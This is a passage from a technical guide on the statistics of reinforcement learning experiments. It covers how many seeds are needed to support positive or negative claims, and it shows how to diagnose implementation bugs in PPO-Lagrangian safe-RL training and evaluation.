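Measurements of one trained model can vary little even when results differ widely between seeds, because they all share whatever shift that model's seed produced. For the walking robot, episodes of one run differed by about 44, while runs differed by about 283. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that one seed is sometimes enough because measurements within a single trial can show that the variance between seeds must be small. Its example is a result that changed by only about 1.6 percentage points across different settings of sampling temperature, which controls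 how randomly the model picks words. Those measurements all come from the same trained model, so they don't rule out a larger difference between seeds.

The guide's practical rule is better than the argument given for it. Under that rule, a single seed is enough to support a speed measurement repeated over several batches, but not a two-point accuracy gain from training. This fits the variance formula, since a program's speed usually depends much less on the seed than a trained agent's behaviour does.

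### One failure in one run

Suppose the researcher ignores the size of the excess and records only that the run failed. Let p be the share of seeds on which the setup fails. An exact binomial interval gives the range of p that is compatible with k failures in n runs. Its 95% limits solve these two equations:

lower limit: Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from k to n

upper limit: Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from 0 to k

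C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. At the lower limit, there is a 2.5% chance of k or more failures, and at the upper limit a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. With one failure in one run, the first equation reduces to p = 0.025. The second has no solution, because one run always has at most one failure, so the upper limit is 100%. (When all n runs fail, the lower limit is the nth root of 0.025.)

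The 95% interval for the failure rate is therefore 2.5% to 100%, which just includes a setup that fails on only one seed in 40. This interval also assumes that the run definitely failed, which the 20 episodes at checkpoint 10 don't establish.

One failed seed can still be good evidence against a strong claim. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the claim is true. If the claim is that the method passes on at least a share q of seeds, the p-value of a single failure is at most 1 − q. That bound is 0.01 for the claim that at least 99% of seeds pass, which is good evidence against it, but 0.20 for the claim that at least 80% pass, which is little reason to reject it.

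Many published claims are weaker than either. Spoor and colleagues reported an average cost within the limit, but by the estimate given earlier, about 35% of single runs with their setup would fail. One failed repeat of that experiment would therefore give a p-value of 0.35 against the reported result.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about p and updates it. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, then one failure weights each rate in proportion to p, giving a probability density of 2p. The mean of this distribution, 2/3, is the probability that the next seed fails. Its central 95% runs from 16% to 99%, a narrower range than the exact interval because the starting belief adds information.

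The answer depends heavily on that starting belief. In one convenient family of beliefs, the researcher reasons as if they had already seen *a* failures and *b* passes. After one real failure, the probability that the next seed fails is (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1). The uniform belief has *a* and *b* both equal to 1.

| Starting belief | a | b | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after |
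|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half of seeds fail | 10 | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| Any failure rate is equally likely | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Nearly all seeds fail or nearly all pass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 92% |
| Most seeds pass | 1 | 9 | 10% | 18% |

Under each of the first three beliefs, the chance of failure is 50% before the run. After a failed run, it rises to 52%, 67% and 92% respectively. A researcher who suspects a bug may be close to the third belief, since many bugs affect every seed. A researcher who knows that the setup works on some seeds and not others is closer to the first, and learns very little from one more failure.

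### One new run against many baseline runs

A researcher may have one run of a new method and many runs of an older one. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Crawford and Howell (1998), in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived From Small Samples*, proposed a t-test for this case. If x is the new run's cost, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n baseline runs, then:

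t = (x − x̄) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

The researcher compares t with a t-distribution that has n − 1 degrees of freedom. Inside the square root, the 1 accounts for random variation in the new run, and the 1/n accounts for error in the baseline mean. The standard deviation comes from the baseline alone because it can't be calculated from one run. The null hypothesis is that the new run is another draw from the baseline distribution. *A taste for words and sounds* explains this hypothesis when applying the test to a person with synesthesia.

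| Baseline seeds | Critical t | Distance needed, in baseline standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.1 |

These distances are for two-sided significance at the 5% level, so an ordinary baseline run would lie at least this far out, in either direction, 5% of the time.

Two simpler calculations give too many false alarms. The first treats the baseline's standard deviation as exactly known and flags a new run more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. With five baseline seeds, this wrongly flags about 15% of ordinary runs. The second is a one-sample t-test. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* points out that this test treats the new score as a fixed number with no variance. With five baseline seeds, it flags any run more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, which wrongly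 flags about a third of ordinary runs.

Suppose the researcher in the example has ten baseline runs from an established setup on the same task, each evaluated on 20 episodes. The runs' costs average 24, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The new run's cost of 31 is only 1.04 standard deviations above that average, with a p-value of about 0.35. Its cost would have had to be about 40 to be significantly worse.

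The same run could support a claim against a different baseline. If ten runs of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, averaged 60 with the same standard deviation, a cost of 31 would be 4.3 standard deviations below their mean, with a p-value of about 0.003. The run would then be good evidence that the new setup lowers cost, even though it missed the limit. If the PPO runs had a standard deviation of 15 instead, 31 would be only 1.9 standard deviations below their mean, short of the 2.4 needed.

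The test is valid only if the runs are independent and the baseline costs are roughly normal. The researcher also has to evaluate every run in the same way, because s includes episode error, and a new run with fewer episodes would be noisier than the baseline runs. The new run can't have been picked from several because it looked unusual. If the test rejects, the new setup may have a different average, but it may also just be more variable, or its code may have a bug.

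Normality is the assumption most likely to fail. *Disentangling interoception*, a study of stroke patients, describes the test as robust to non-normal scores with as few as about five controls. That robustness may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where results can fall into separate groups. Patterson and colleagues show this with many runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, on a task in which a car has to drive out of a valley. The agents averaged about 425 steps, but most needed about 500 and some only 250. Chan and colleagues describe a similar pattern during training, with some results still near the starting level and others near the final one.

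Suppose one baseline seed in ten fails to learn at all. Five baseline seeds would then have a 59% chance of including no failures, and their costs might all be close together. If the new run happened to fail in this way, its cost could be many standard deviations from their mean even though nothing about the setup had changed.

A rank test doesn't assume normality, but with n baseline seeds its one-sided p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). If the new run is just another baseline run, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being the worst is 1/(n + 1). With ten baseline seeds, the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 baseline seeds, or 39 if the test is two-sided.

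Tetteh and Fleming show that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to split the runs into groups of the given sizes. With three runs in each group, it is 1/20. Reaching the same value with a single run of the new method takes nineteen baseline runs, so a researcher with a small budget usually does better to run the new method a few more times than to keep adding baseline seeds.

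### When one failure refutes a claim

A single failure can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. If a method guarantees that every run ends with a safe policy, one valid run that ends with an unsafe policy disproves the guarantee. That run can't refute a claim that the method is safe on average over seeds, because an average allows for individual failures.

PPO-Lagrangian, as people run it, comes with no guarantee for every run. But suppose the example run had used a method that did. What checkpoint 10 could refute would depend on what exactly was guaranteed:

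| Guarantee | What checkpoint 10 shows |
|---|---|
| Every episode of the final policy costs at most 25 | Refuted, because 20 episodes with a mean of 31 must include at least one with a cost of 31 or more |
| Every run's final policy has a mean cost of at most 25 | Undecided, because the 95% interval for the mean includes 25 |
| At least 95% of runs end with a safe policy | A p-value of 0.05 at most, if more episodes confirm the failure |
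| The average cost over seeds is at most 25 | Not refuted, because other seeds may have lower costs |
| Cost reaches the limit if training continues forever | Not refuted, because training stopped after 2 million steps |

A guarantee also has assumptions, and a run is a counterexample only if it met them. A proof may assume, for instance, that some policy can meet the limit, that training starts from a safe policy, or that the algorithm knows the exact cost of each policy. The example run estimated cost from 20 episodes per update, so it would break the last assumption. A failure shows that the theorem is wrong, the run broke an assumption, or the code departed from the method. If experts have checked the proof, an error in the theorem is the least likely explanation. The failure may still matter to anyone who wants to use the method, because it can show that the assumptions don't hold in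 practice.

A single passing run refutes the claim that a setup never passes. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which can show what an existing algorithm is capable of, from scientific studies of how it behaves in general. A single passing run is useful as a demonstration that the setup can work. A single failing run refutes only the claim that the setup never fails, which few people would have believed.

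### Running the same seed again

If the program is fully deterministic, rerunning the same seed after a surprising failure repeats the first run exactly. That confirms the record of the first run but adds no evidence about the setup.

In practice, a second run with the same seed often gives a different result. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. That tiny difference can eventually change one action, which changes the robot's next state and then all the data it learns from. The seed also doesn't fully control some simulators. Tetteh and Fleming found that one of their simulators gave different starting positions for the same requested seed, and that another could change the traffic at each reset, regardless of the scenario seed.

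They also trained the same setup twice with the same five seeds. The method was PPO-Lagrangian with a reward bonus from a model that compares images with text, and the task was to drive a race car around a track with barriers under a cost limit of 25. The table gives each run's training cost, averaged over the last ten of its 50 training rounds.

| Seed | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|
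| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |

Seed 456 had the highest cost in the first repetition and the lowest in the second. A researcher who ran only that seed would have reported a failure from one repetition and a comfortable pass from the other. If the researcher had used only the final round, seed 456 would have passed both times, and seed 789 would have changed from a pass at 23.1 to a failure at 27.0. On another level of the same task, four of five pairs of identically configured runs differed more than twofold in cost in at least one round of training. (None of the trained cars that were tested for progress completed even the first stage of the harder track, so a low cost there is no sign of good driving.)

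These results don't show how much the seed number still matters. Across the five seeds, the correlation between the two repetitions is −0.38 for the ten-round averages and 0.74 for the final round, and five pairs are too few to tell which is more accurate. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* reports a more direct test, where pairs of runs shared their initial network weights and first batch of experience but had different randomness afterwards. Over ten runs per task, the correlation between their scores was noisy but stayed around zero, so on those tasks, at least, most of the chance variation came from later in training.

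When a rerun with the same seed diverges from the first run, it is probably close to an independent run of the same setup. If the rerun passes, the first failure wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the researcher should keep both results and report one failure in two runs.

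## How many more seeds a negative claim needs

After a failed run, the obvious next step is to train more seeds. A few failures in a row are enough to refute a claim that the setup usually works, but it can take dozens of runs to show that it hardly ever works or is no better than another method.

### What straight failures establish

Suppose the researcher trains several seeds of the example setup and every one fails. The table gives the lower end of the exact binomial interval from the previous section, and p-values against three claims about how often the setup passes.

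| Failures in a row | Lower 95% limit on the failure rate | p-value for "at least 90% pass" | p-value for "at least 80% pass" | p-value for "at least 50% pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 48% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 69% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

At the 5% level, two straight failures are enough to reject the claim that at least 90% of seeds pass, or even that at least 80% do. Rejecting the claim that at least half pass takes five. After five failures, the confidence interval for the failure rate still includes 50%, since its lower limit is 48%. This differs from the test result because the interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, while the p-values allow 5% on one side.

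Stronger negative claims require many more runs. If one seed in four passed, ten straight failures would still happen about 5.6% of the time, so ten straight failures support the claim that the setup usually fails, but not the claim that it doesn't work. Showing that at least 90% of seeds fail takes 29 straight failures.

A single passing seed greatly weakens a negative result from a small sample. With four failures in five seeds, the lower limit on the failure rate drops to 28%, and the p-value for the claim that at least half of seeds pass rises to 0.19. With nine failures in ten, the same p-value is 0.01, so a researcher who plans for ten seeds can still reject that claim if one passes.

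The number of seeds needed also depends on whether the first failure counts as evidence. Suppose 80% of seeds pass, and the researcher trains a second seed only when the first one fails. The second seed will also fail in 20% of these follow-ups, even though the p-value calculated from both runs is 0.04. A cleaner method treats the first run as the reason for suspicion and calculates p-values only from the new seeds. Refuting "at least 80% pass" then takes two new failures instead of one.

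All these figures assume that each failure is real, so the researcher should evaluate each new policy on closer to 200 episodes than 20.

Claims about average cost need a different calculation. With the spreads assumed earlier, single-run means based on 20 episodes have a standard deviation of 6.7. If the average over seeds stayed at 31, five seeds would give a 95% interval of 22.7 to 39.3, which includes the limit of 25. With eight seeds, the interval would just exclude the limit. If the true average is 31, a researcher would need about 12 seeds for an 80% chance of excluding the limit.

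### How quickly intervals narrow in practice

CRAX, the benchmark that supplied several of the earlier results, makes this kind of repetition fast. Tomilin and colleagues run the simulator and the training on a graphics processor, with thousands of copies of the environment in parallel. On three tasks that also exist in Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX reached 25 to 180 times that simulator's highest speed. CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

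They used this speed to measure how many seeds a comparison needs. They trained eight baselines (seven safe reinforcement learning methods and ordinary PPO) on the easiest level of all eight tasks, with 20 seeds each and 500 million steps per run. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over baselines and over reward and cost. This average fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and they concluded that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks.

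Much of that early drop would occur on any benchmark. For normally distributed results with a fixed standard deviation, the half-width of a t-interval is 9.0 standard deviations at two seeds, 2.5 at three, 1.2 at five, 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at twenty. Five seeds may still be too few, even though the curve flattens after that. A half-width of 22% around a mean cost of 31 gives an interval of about 24 to 38, which includes the limit of 25.

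The half-width also varied widely around this average from task to task. At ten seeds, it was around 5% on the Goal and Circle tasks but about 30% on three others. Tomilin and colleagues found that it stayed near 30% on the hardest tasks even at twenty seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

On two tasks, Reach and Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If results were normally distributed, this would happen only about 4% of the time for any one method and measurement. It is more likely when runs occasionally fail to learn, because three seeds will often include no failed runs.

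### Why tests mislead at three to five seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

Part of that result probably comes from applying the test across the whole training curve, where points are correlated in the same way as checkpoints. If each run contributed only one number, a two-sided permutation test on two groups of five couldn't give a p-value below about 0.008. Still, the two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and many papers at the time relied on five runs or fewer.

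Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, gave a similar demonstration with final scores. They compared "Algo1" with "Algo2" on the same runner, using five seeds each, and got a p-value of 0.031, although both were the same program. A 5% test gives such a false alarm once in 20 comparisons even when it works perfectly, so they also measured how often it happens. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted the significant differences. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave slightly more than 5% false alarms, and a bootstrap test gave about 10%.

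A bootstrap draws many artificial samples from the measured results, with repeats allowed, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of their means. With three seeds, one draw in 27 consists of the lowest result three times. That is 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. For any symmetric distribution, all three results fall on the same side of the true average one time in four, so the "95%" interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five seeds and normally distributed results, the figure is about 84%.

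The t-test corrects for small samples by using a larger critical value, and the correction is exact for normally distributed results. The test becomes unreliable when a few seeds fail badly, as in the baseline runs earlier. Suppose nine seeds in ten end with a cost near 20 and the tenth ends at 100. The average cost is 28, which exceeds the limit of 25. But more often than not, a sample of five seeds will include no bad ones. The t-interval will then be centered near 20 and exclude the true average, so the researcher would report a clear pass. Five results are also too few to show whether the distribution has this shape.

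Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap, with a significance threshold below 0.05, and advise against bootstrapping fewer than 20 results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) prefer reporting intervals to using significance tests, because readers too easily turn a p-value into a yes or no. They accept that most researchers can do only 3 to 10 runs per task, so they pool many tasks and bootstrap the runs within each one. Three runs on each of 26 Atari games give 78 scores to resample, whereas three runs on a single safety task give only three. Even with all 26 games, they found that three runs per game produce intervals that are too narrow.

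Agarwal and colleagues tested how many runs a reliable comparison needs by running each of five algorithms 100 times on the 26 games and drawing smaller samples from the results. The usual summary, the median score over games, took 50 to 100 runs to stabilize, but most published results on that benchmark came from three or five runs. They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by 25%. It took about 25 runs for the median to show this improvement reliably, and about 100 runs when the increase was 10%.

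"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs. The interquartile mean suits a comparison of typical performance but can be a poor choice for a safety cost, because it discards the worst quarter of runs, which may be the unsafe ones.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

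A negative result often takes the form of a comparison, such as "the new method is no safer than the old one". Before training, a researcher can calculate how many seeds the comparison needs. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the number of seeds per method is roughly:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of results across runs, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

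With σ at 6.7 and a difference of 6 in mean cost, the formula gives about 20 seeds per method. Halving the difference to 3 quadruples the number to about 78. Evaluating each policy for 200 episodes instead of 20 lowers σ to 5.2, so 12 seeds per method are enough for a difference of 6.

Researchers can also use the calculation in reverse to see what a published comparison could have detected. The table uses the t-distribution, which matters for small samples.

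| Seeds per method | Difference detectable with 80% power, in standard deviations | The same difference in cost, if σ is 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 6 |

A comparison with three seeds per method would therefore usually miss a drop in cost from 31 to 25, which would be enough to make the failing example run pass.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm called DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a difference that large, and that ten seeds would cut this to 19%. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037. Someone who had stopped at five might have reported that the choice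 of noise made no difference.

Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. By the same formula, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten.

The least reliable input to any power calculation is σ, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues show that a pilot with five seeds can easily underestimate σ by 40%. In their example, this error would lead a researcher to plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 seeds, which is more than most researchers can run for the whole experiment. An easier precaution is to repeat the calculation with σ increased by 50%, which raises the required number of seeds by a factor of 2.25.

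### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Suppose the old method has a mean cost of 31 and the new one 27, each with five seeds and a standard deviation of 6.7. The p-value is about 0.37, and the 95% interval for the reduction in cost runs from −5.8 to 13.8, so the new method could be somewhat worse or much better. A researcher who writes "the new method does not reduce cost" has mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. Colas et al. and Agarwal et al. both warn against this mistake.

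When an experiment can't settle a difference between methods, researchers can say so. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a robot arm by imitation and found one method ahead of another "by a margin this study does not fully resolve". Cowling also tested the same trained models twice, with ten attempts each time, and the two success counts differed by 2 on average, about what chance alone would produce for an arm that succeeds half the time.

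To claim equality, the researcher needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least some margin, which the researcher chooses before training as the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the new method is better by at least the margin and one against the hypothesis that it is worse by at least the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

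With a margin of 5 and a σ of 6.7, five seeds per method can't show equivalence, because the 90% interval extends about 7.9 on each side even if the two averages match exactly. If the methods really are equal, about 31 seeds per method give an 80% chance of showing it. Showing only that the new method brings no useful improvement requires just one of the two tests, the one against "better by at least 5", and takes about 23 seeds per method. Most comparisons in the field use fewer seeds than either number, so many published negative comparisons are probably undecided.

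### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Every extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, so researchers should account for this if they save compute by training a few seeds and adding more only when the p-value is still too high. If two methods are identical and the researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of seeds, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and it keeps rising with each further batch.

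Counting failures has the same problem. Suppose exactly 80% of seeds pass, and a researcher wants to refute the claim that at least 80% do. If they test once, after ten seeds, they will wrongly refute it 3.3% of the time. If they test after every seed and stop as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less, that rises to 8.1% within ten seeds.

The opposite habit is to keep training new seeds until one passes and report only that one. If 80% of seeds fail, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. Henderson and colleagues noted that papers often reported the best few of several runs, which has a similar but milder effect.

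Adaptive stopping saves seeds without adding false alarms. The researcher decides in advance how many times to test and uses a stricter threshold for every test than a single test would need. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false alarm rate near 5%. A large difference will then show up after a batch or two, so only close comparisons need the full number of seeds. AdaStop, a procedure for comparing reinforcement learning agents, takes a similar approach. Researchers run seeds in batches and compare the agents after each batch with a permutation test, using thresholds that allow for the repeated testing.

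Testing on many tasks also increases false alarms. With eight independent tasks and no real differences, testing each task at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of finding a difference on at least one. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006 for eight tasks.

### Seeds in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and these runs can be too expensive to repeat many times. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the power formula to training runs on one or a few graphics processors. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds for each of the two setups compared. Detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 seeds per setup, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

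These seed counts depend heavily on the standard deviation, which Verma measured only on his own runs. If it were 3 points instead of 5, the same gains would take 6, 16 and 36 seeds. When Verma stored the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format, the standard deviation fell to about a third of its earlier value, which cut the number of seeds for one comparison from 56 to about 6 or 7. Anyone planning a study should therefore estimate the standard deviation for their own model, task and training code.

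Verma also reports mistakenly concluding, from a single seed, that training with the 4-bit format gave the same quality as training with the usual 16-bit one. He retracted this claim after it failed a check of his old results against the number of seeds each claim needed. His finding that the 4-bit runs had lower variance passed the same check.

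## Implementation failure

An implementation failure is a gap between the method a researcher specified and the code that ran. If the gap is in the training code, the agent learned something the method doesn't prescribe. A gap in the evaluation code means the measured safety cost isn't that of the trained policy. Running more seeds can't reveal either problem, because every seed runs the same code. If a bug keeps the cost signal from reaching the learner, ten seeds will probably all fail, and the result will look like strong evidence against the method.

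### What counts as the specified method

The researcher needs an exact description of the method to find a gap, but published equations often leave out details that matter. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine features of the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales and clips rewards, and it normalizes observations to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

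"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" switched four of nine PPO implementation details on and off in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking robots, with five seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each combination. Three of the four had a large effect on reward. In a further comparison with at least 80 agents per estimate, these details affected reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. A researcher who implements PPO from the equations alone can therefore get much worse results even if the code has no errors.

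*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared several implementations of the same algorithms and traced their different results mainly to inconsistencies in the code. Swapping implementations reversed the outcome of an earlier study. So a report of a negative result should state which code defines the method, such as a particular version of a library.

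### Faults in training

PPO-Lagrangian uses cost in two places, and either can fail separately. The multiplier update compares cost with the limit, and the policy update subtracts λ times cost from reward. Simulators for safe reinforcement learning often return cost separately from reward, and code written for ordinary reinforcement learning may drop it. The training log then shows a cost of zero, while the cost measured in evaluation is 58. If cost reaches the multiplier update but not the policy update, the multiplier rises normally but has no effect on the policy.

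A researcher can test both connections at once by replacing the policy with a script that keeps the robot in a hazard for exactly 100 steps, fixing λ at 2, and printing the values each update receives. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, the multiplier update should receive an episode cost of 100, and the policy update should receive a penalty of 2 on each of those 100 steps.

A sign error in the policy update rewards the agent for unsafe events. Higher cost then raises the multiplier λ, which increases that reward, until the robot spends as much time as it can in hazards. A sign error in the multiplier update is less obvious. λ stays at zero while cost is above the limit, because the update rule doesn't let it go negative. Two calculations by hand will catch this error. With the example run's settings, a cost of 58 should raise λ from 0 to 0.033, and a cost of 10 should then lower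 it to 0.018.

Scale errors often come from mixing costs per step with costs per episode. Tomilin and colleagues divide the limit of 25 by the episode length, which gives 0.025 per step for an episode of 1,000 steps. Their multiplier learning rate of 3 suits differences of a few hundredths between the cost and the limit. In code that uses episode totals, the same rate would raise the example run's multiplier from 0 to 99 in one update. Comparing a cost of 0.058 per step with a limit of 25 per episode would instead keep the multiplier at zero throughout training.

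PPO's own rescaling can cause a similar error. If the code divides rewards by 10 but not costs, a multiplier of 1.7 cancels 17 units of the original reward for each unit of cost. If it subtracts the penalty first and then clips the result to between −10 and 10, no multiplier can make an unsafe step count for less than −10. A multiplier whose size doesn't fit the agent's behaviour suggests a scale error. The researcher can check for one by printing the reward and penalty for a single step just before the policy update and comparing them with values calculated by hand.

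Mishandling time limits is a subtler fault. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the discounted future reward from each state, and PPO-Lagrangian usually has another critic for cost. If an episode ends because the robot fell over, no more reward or cost follows. If it ends because the 1,000 steps ran out, the robot could have carried on, so the code should add the critics' estimates of the reward and cost that would have followed. Code that treats both endings as terminal trains the critics to predict that reward and cost stop at the cutoff. Since the robot usually can't observe how much time is left, this error spreads to states throughout the episode.

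This fault makes the cost critic's predictions consistently lower than the discounted costs that follow. A toy environment with a cost of 1 per step and no terminal state is a good test. At a discount factor of 0.99, the critic should learn a value of 100. With the fault, it will settle near 90 if episodes last 1,000 steps and near 60 if they last 200. The effect would therefore probably be too small to explain ten failed checkpoints in the example run, but it could matter more with shorter episodes or a discount factor closer to 1.

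### The discounting fault in full

A single mismatch between discounted and undiscounted cost can make every checkpoint fail. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 0.05 per step for 1,000 steps. Its episode cost is 50, twice the limit, but its discounted cost is:

0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 5

If the multiplier update receives the discounted figure, it compares 5 with a limit of 25 and treats the agent as very safe.

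| | Correct code | Code with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with the limit | 50 | 5 |
| Difference from the limit | +25 | −20 |
| Change in λ before the floor at zero | +0.025 | −0.020 |
| λ after 100 updates at this cost | 2.5 | 0 |

The multiplier rises only if the discounted cost exceeds 25, which takes a steady cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. This makes the limit ten times as loose as the researcher intended. The multiplier therefore stays at zero, and the agent trains as ordinary PPO. Every checkpoint then fails evaluation, which uses undiscounted cost.

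This mistake is easy to make because the formal definition of the problem uses discounted cost, and implementing that definition literally with d set to 25 produces the error.

With this fault, the multiplier stays at zero, and reward and cost are close to those of an agent trained without a constraint. To test for it, one can log the number that the multiplier update compares with the limit, alongside the undiscounted cost of the same episodes. The two should be equal, but here they would differ by a factor of ten. The policy update can still use discounted costs, as is normal in PPO-Lagrangian, but the comparison with the limit has to be in the same units as the safety metric.

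Converting the limit to 2.5 would fix the example above, but only because its cost is steady. Discounting from the start of the episode puts half the weight on the first 69 steps. Suppose a robot starts in a clear area, meets its first hazard at step 200, and then incurs a cost of 0.1 per step until the end. Its episode cost is 80, but its discounted cost is only about 1.3, which is under the converted limit. Using the undiscounted cost in the multiplier update is safer.

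### Checking the multiplier against the costs

Because the multiplier adds up the excesses over the limit, the researcher can check its logged value against the costs without any new training. In the example run, the excesses of the ten checkpoints add up to 171, and each checkpoint stands for ten updates, so the predicted final multiplier is:

0.001 × 10 × 171 = 1.71

The prediction is approximate because it uses evaluation costs in place of training costs. Using the cost at the start of each block of ten updates instead of the end raises it to about 2.0, if the first block also started at 58. Random error in the ten evaluation means adds about 0.3 either way. A logged value between roughly 1.4 and 2.3 is therefore consistent with the rule. Values far outside that range can help identify the fault:

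| Final multiplier in the log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cost doesn't reach the update, the sign is reversed, or the code compares discounted cost with 25 |
| 0.0017 | The code uses costs and limits per step with a learning rate meant for whole episodes |
| 4.2 | Someone left the cost limit at zero |
| 82 | The code adds up the cost of the 20 training episodes instead of averaging it |

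A multiplier of 82 should have pushed cost far below 31, so a run with both values would suggest a second fault in the policy update.

With the full training log, the researcher can check the multiplier almost exactly. Subtracting 25 from each of the 100 logged training costs, adding up the results, and multiplying by 0.001 should give the logged multiplier to within rounding error. Some programs log a running average of cost, which makes the match less exact.

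Others update the multiplier with Adam, an optimizer that rescales every step to roughly the size of the learning rate. Under Adam, the multiplier would grow by only about 0.001 per update, however large the excess, and end near 0.1. The example run would then depart from its specified update rule, even though the library was working as its developers intended.

A match shows that the multiplier update computed correctly on the costs it received, but the policy update could still fail to use the multiplier, or the simulator could miscount unsafe events.

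### Faults in evaluation

Even if training worked, the evaluation may load a different policy from the one training produced. The usual cause is observation normalisation. The code keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every sensor, and the network receives only normalised readings. These statistics are often stored separately from the network's weights, so a program that saves only the weights leaves them out of the checkpoint.

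Suppose a sensor measures the distance to the nearest hazard, with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5. At 1 metre, the network should receive the normalised value −2, which it has learned to associate with danger. Without the mean and standard deviation, it receives the raw value 1, which in training meant a distance of 2.5 metres, so the robot keeps driving.

Both reward and cost at evaluation will usually be much worse than in the training log. For the example run, the 20 training episodes from the last update should have a mean cost close to checkpoint 10's mean of 31. The standard error of the difference between two such means is about 6.3, so a gap of more than about 13 would be suspicious. A more direct test is to save one observation and the network's output during training, then load the checkpoint in a fresh program and give the network the same observation. The two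 outputs should agree to within rounding error.

Evaluation can also differ from training in how the agent picks actions. During training, the agent samples from the policy's probabilities, but many evaluation programs always take the most probable action, or the mean action if actions are continuous. This is a different policy, and its cost is often lower because the agent no longer strays into hazards through random movements.

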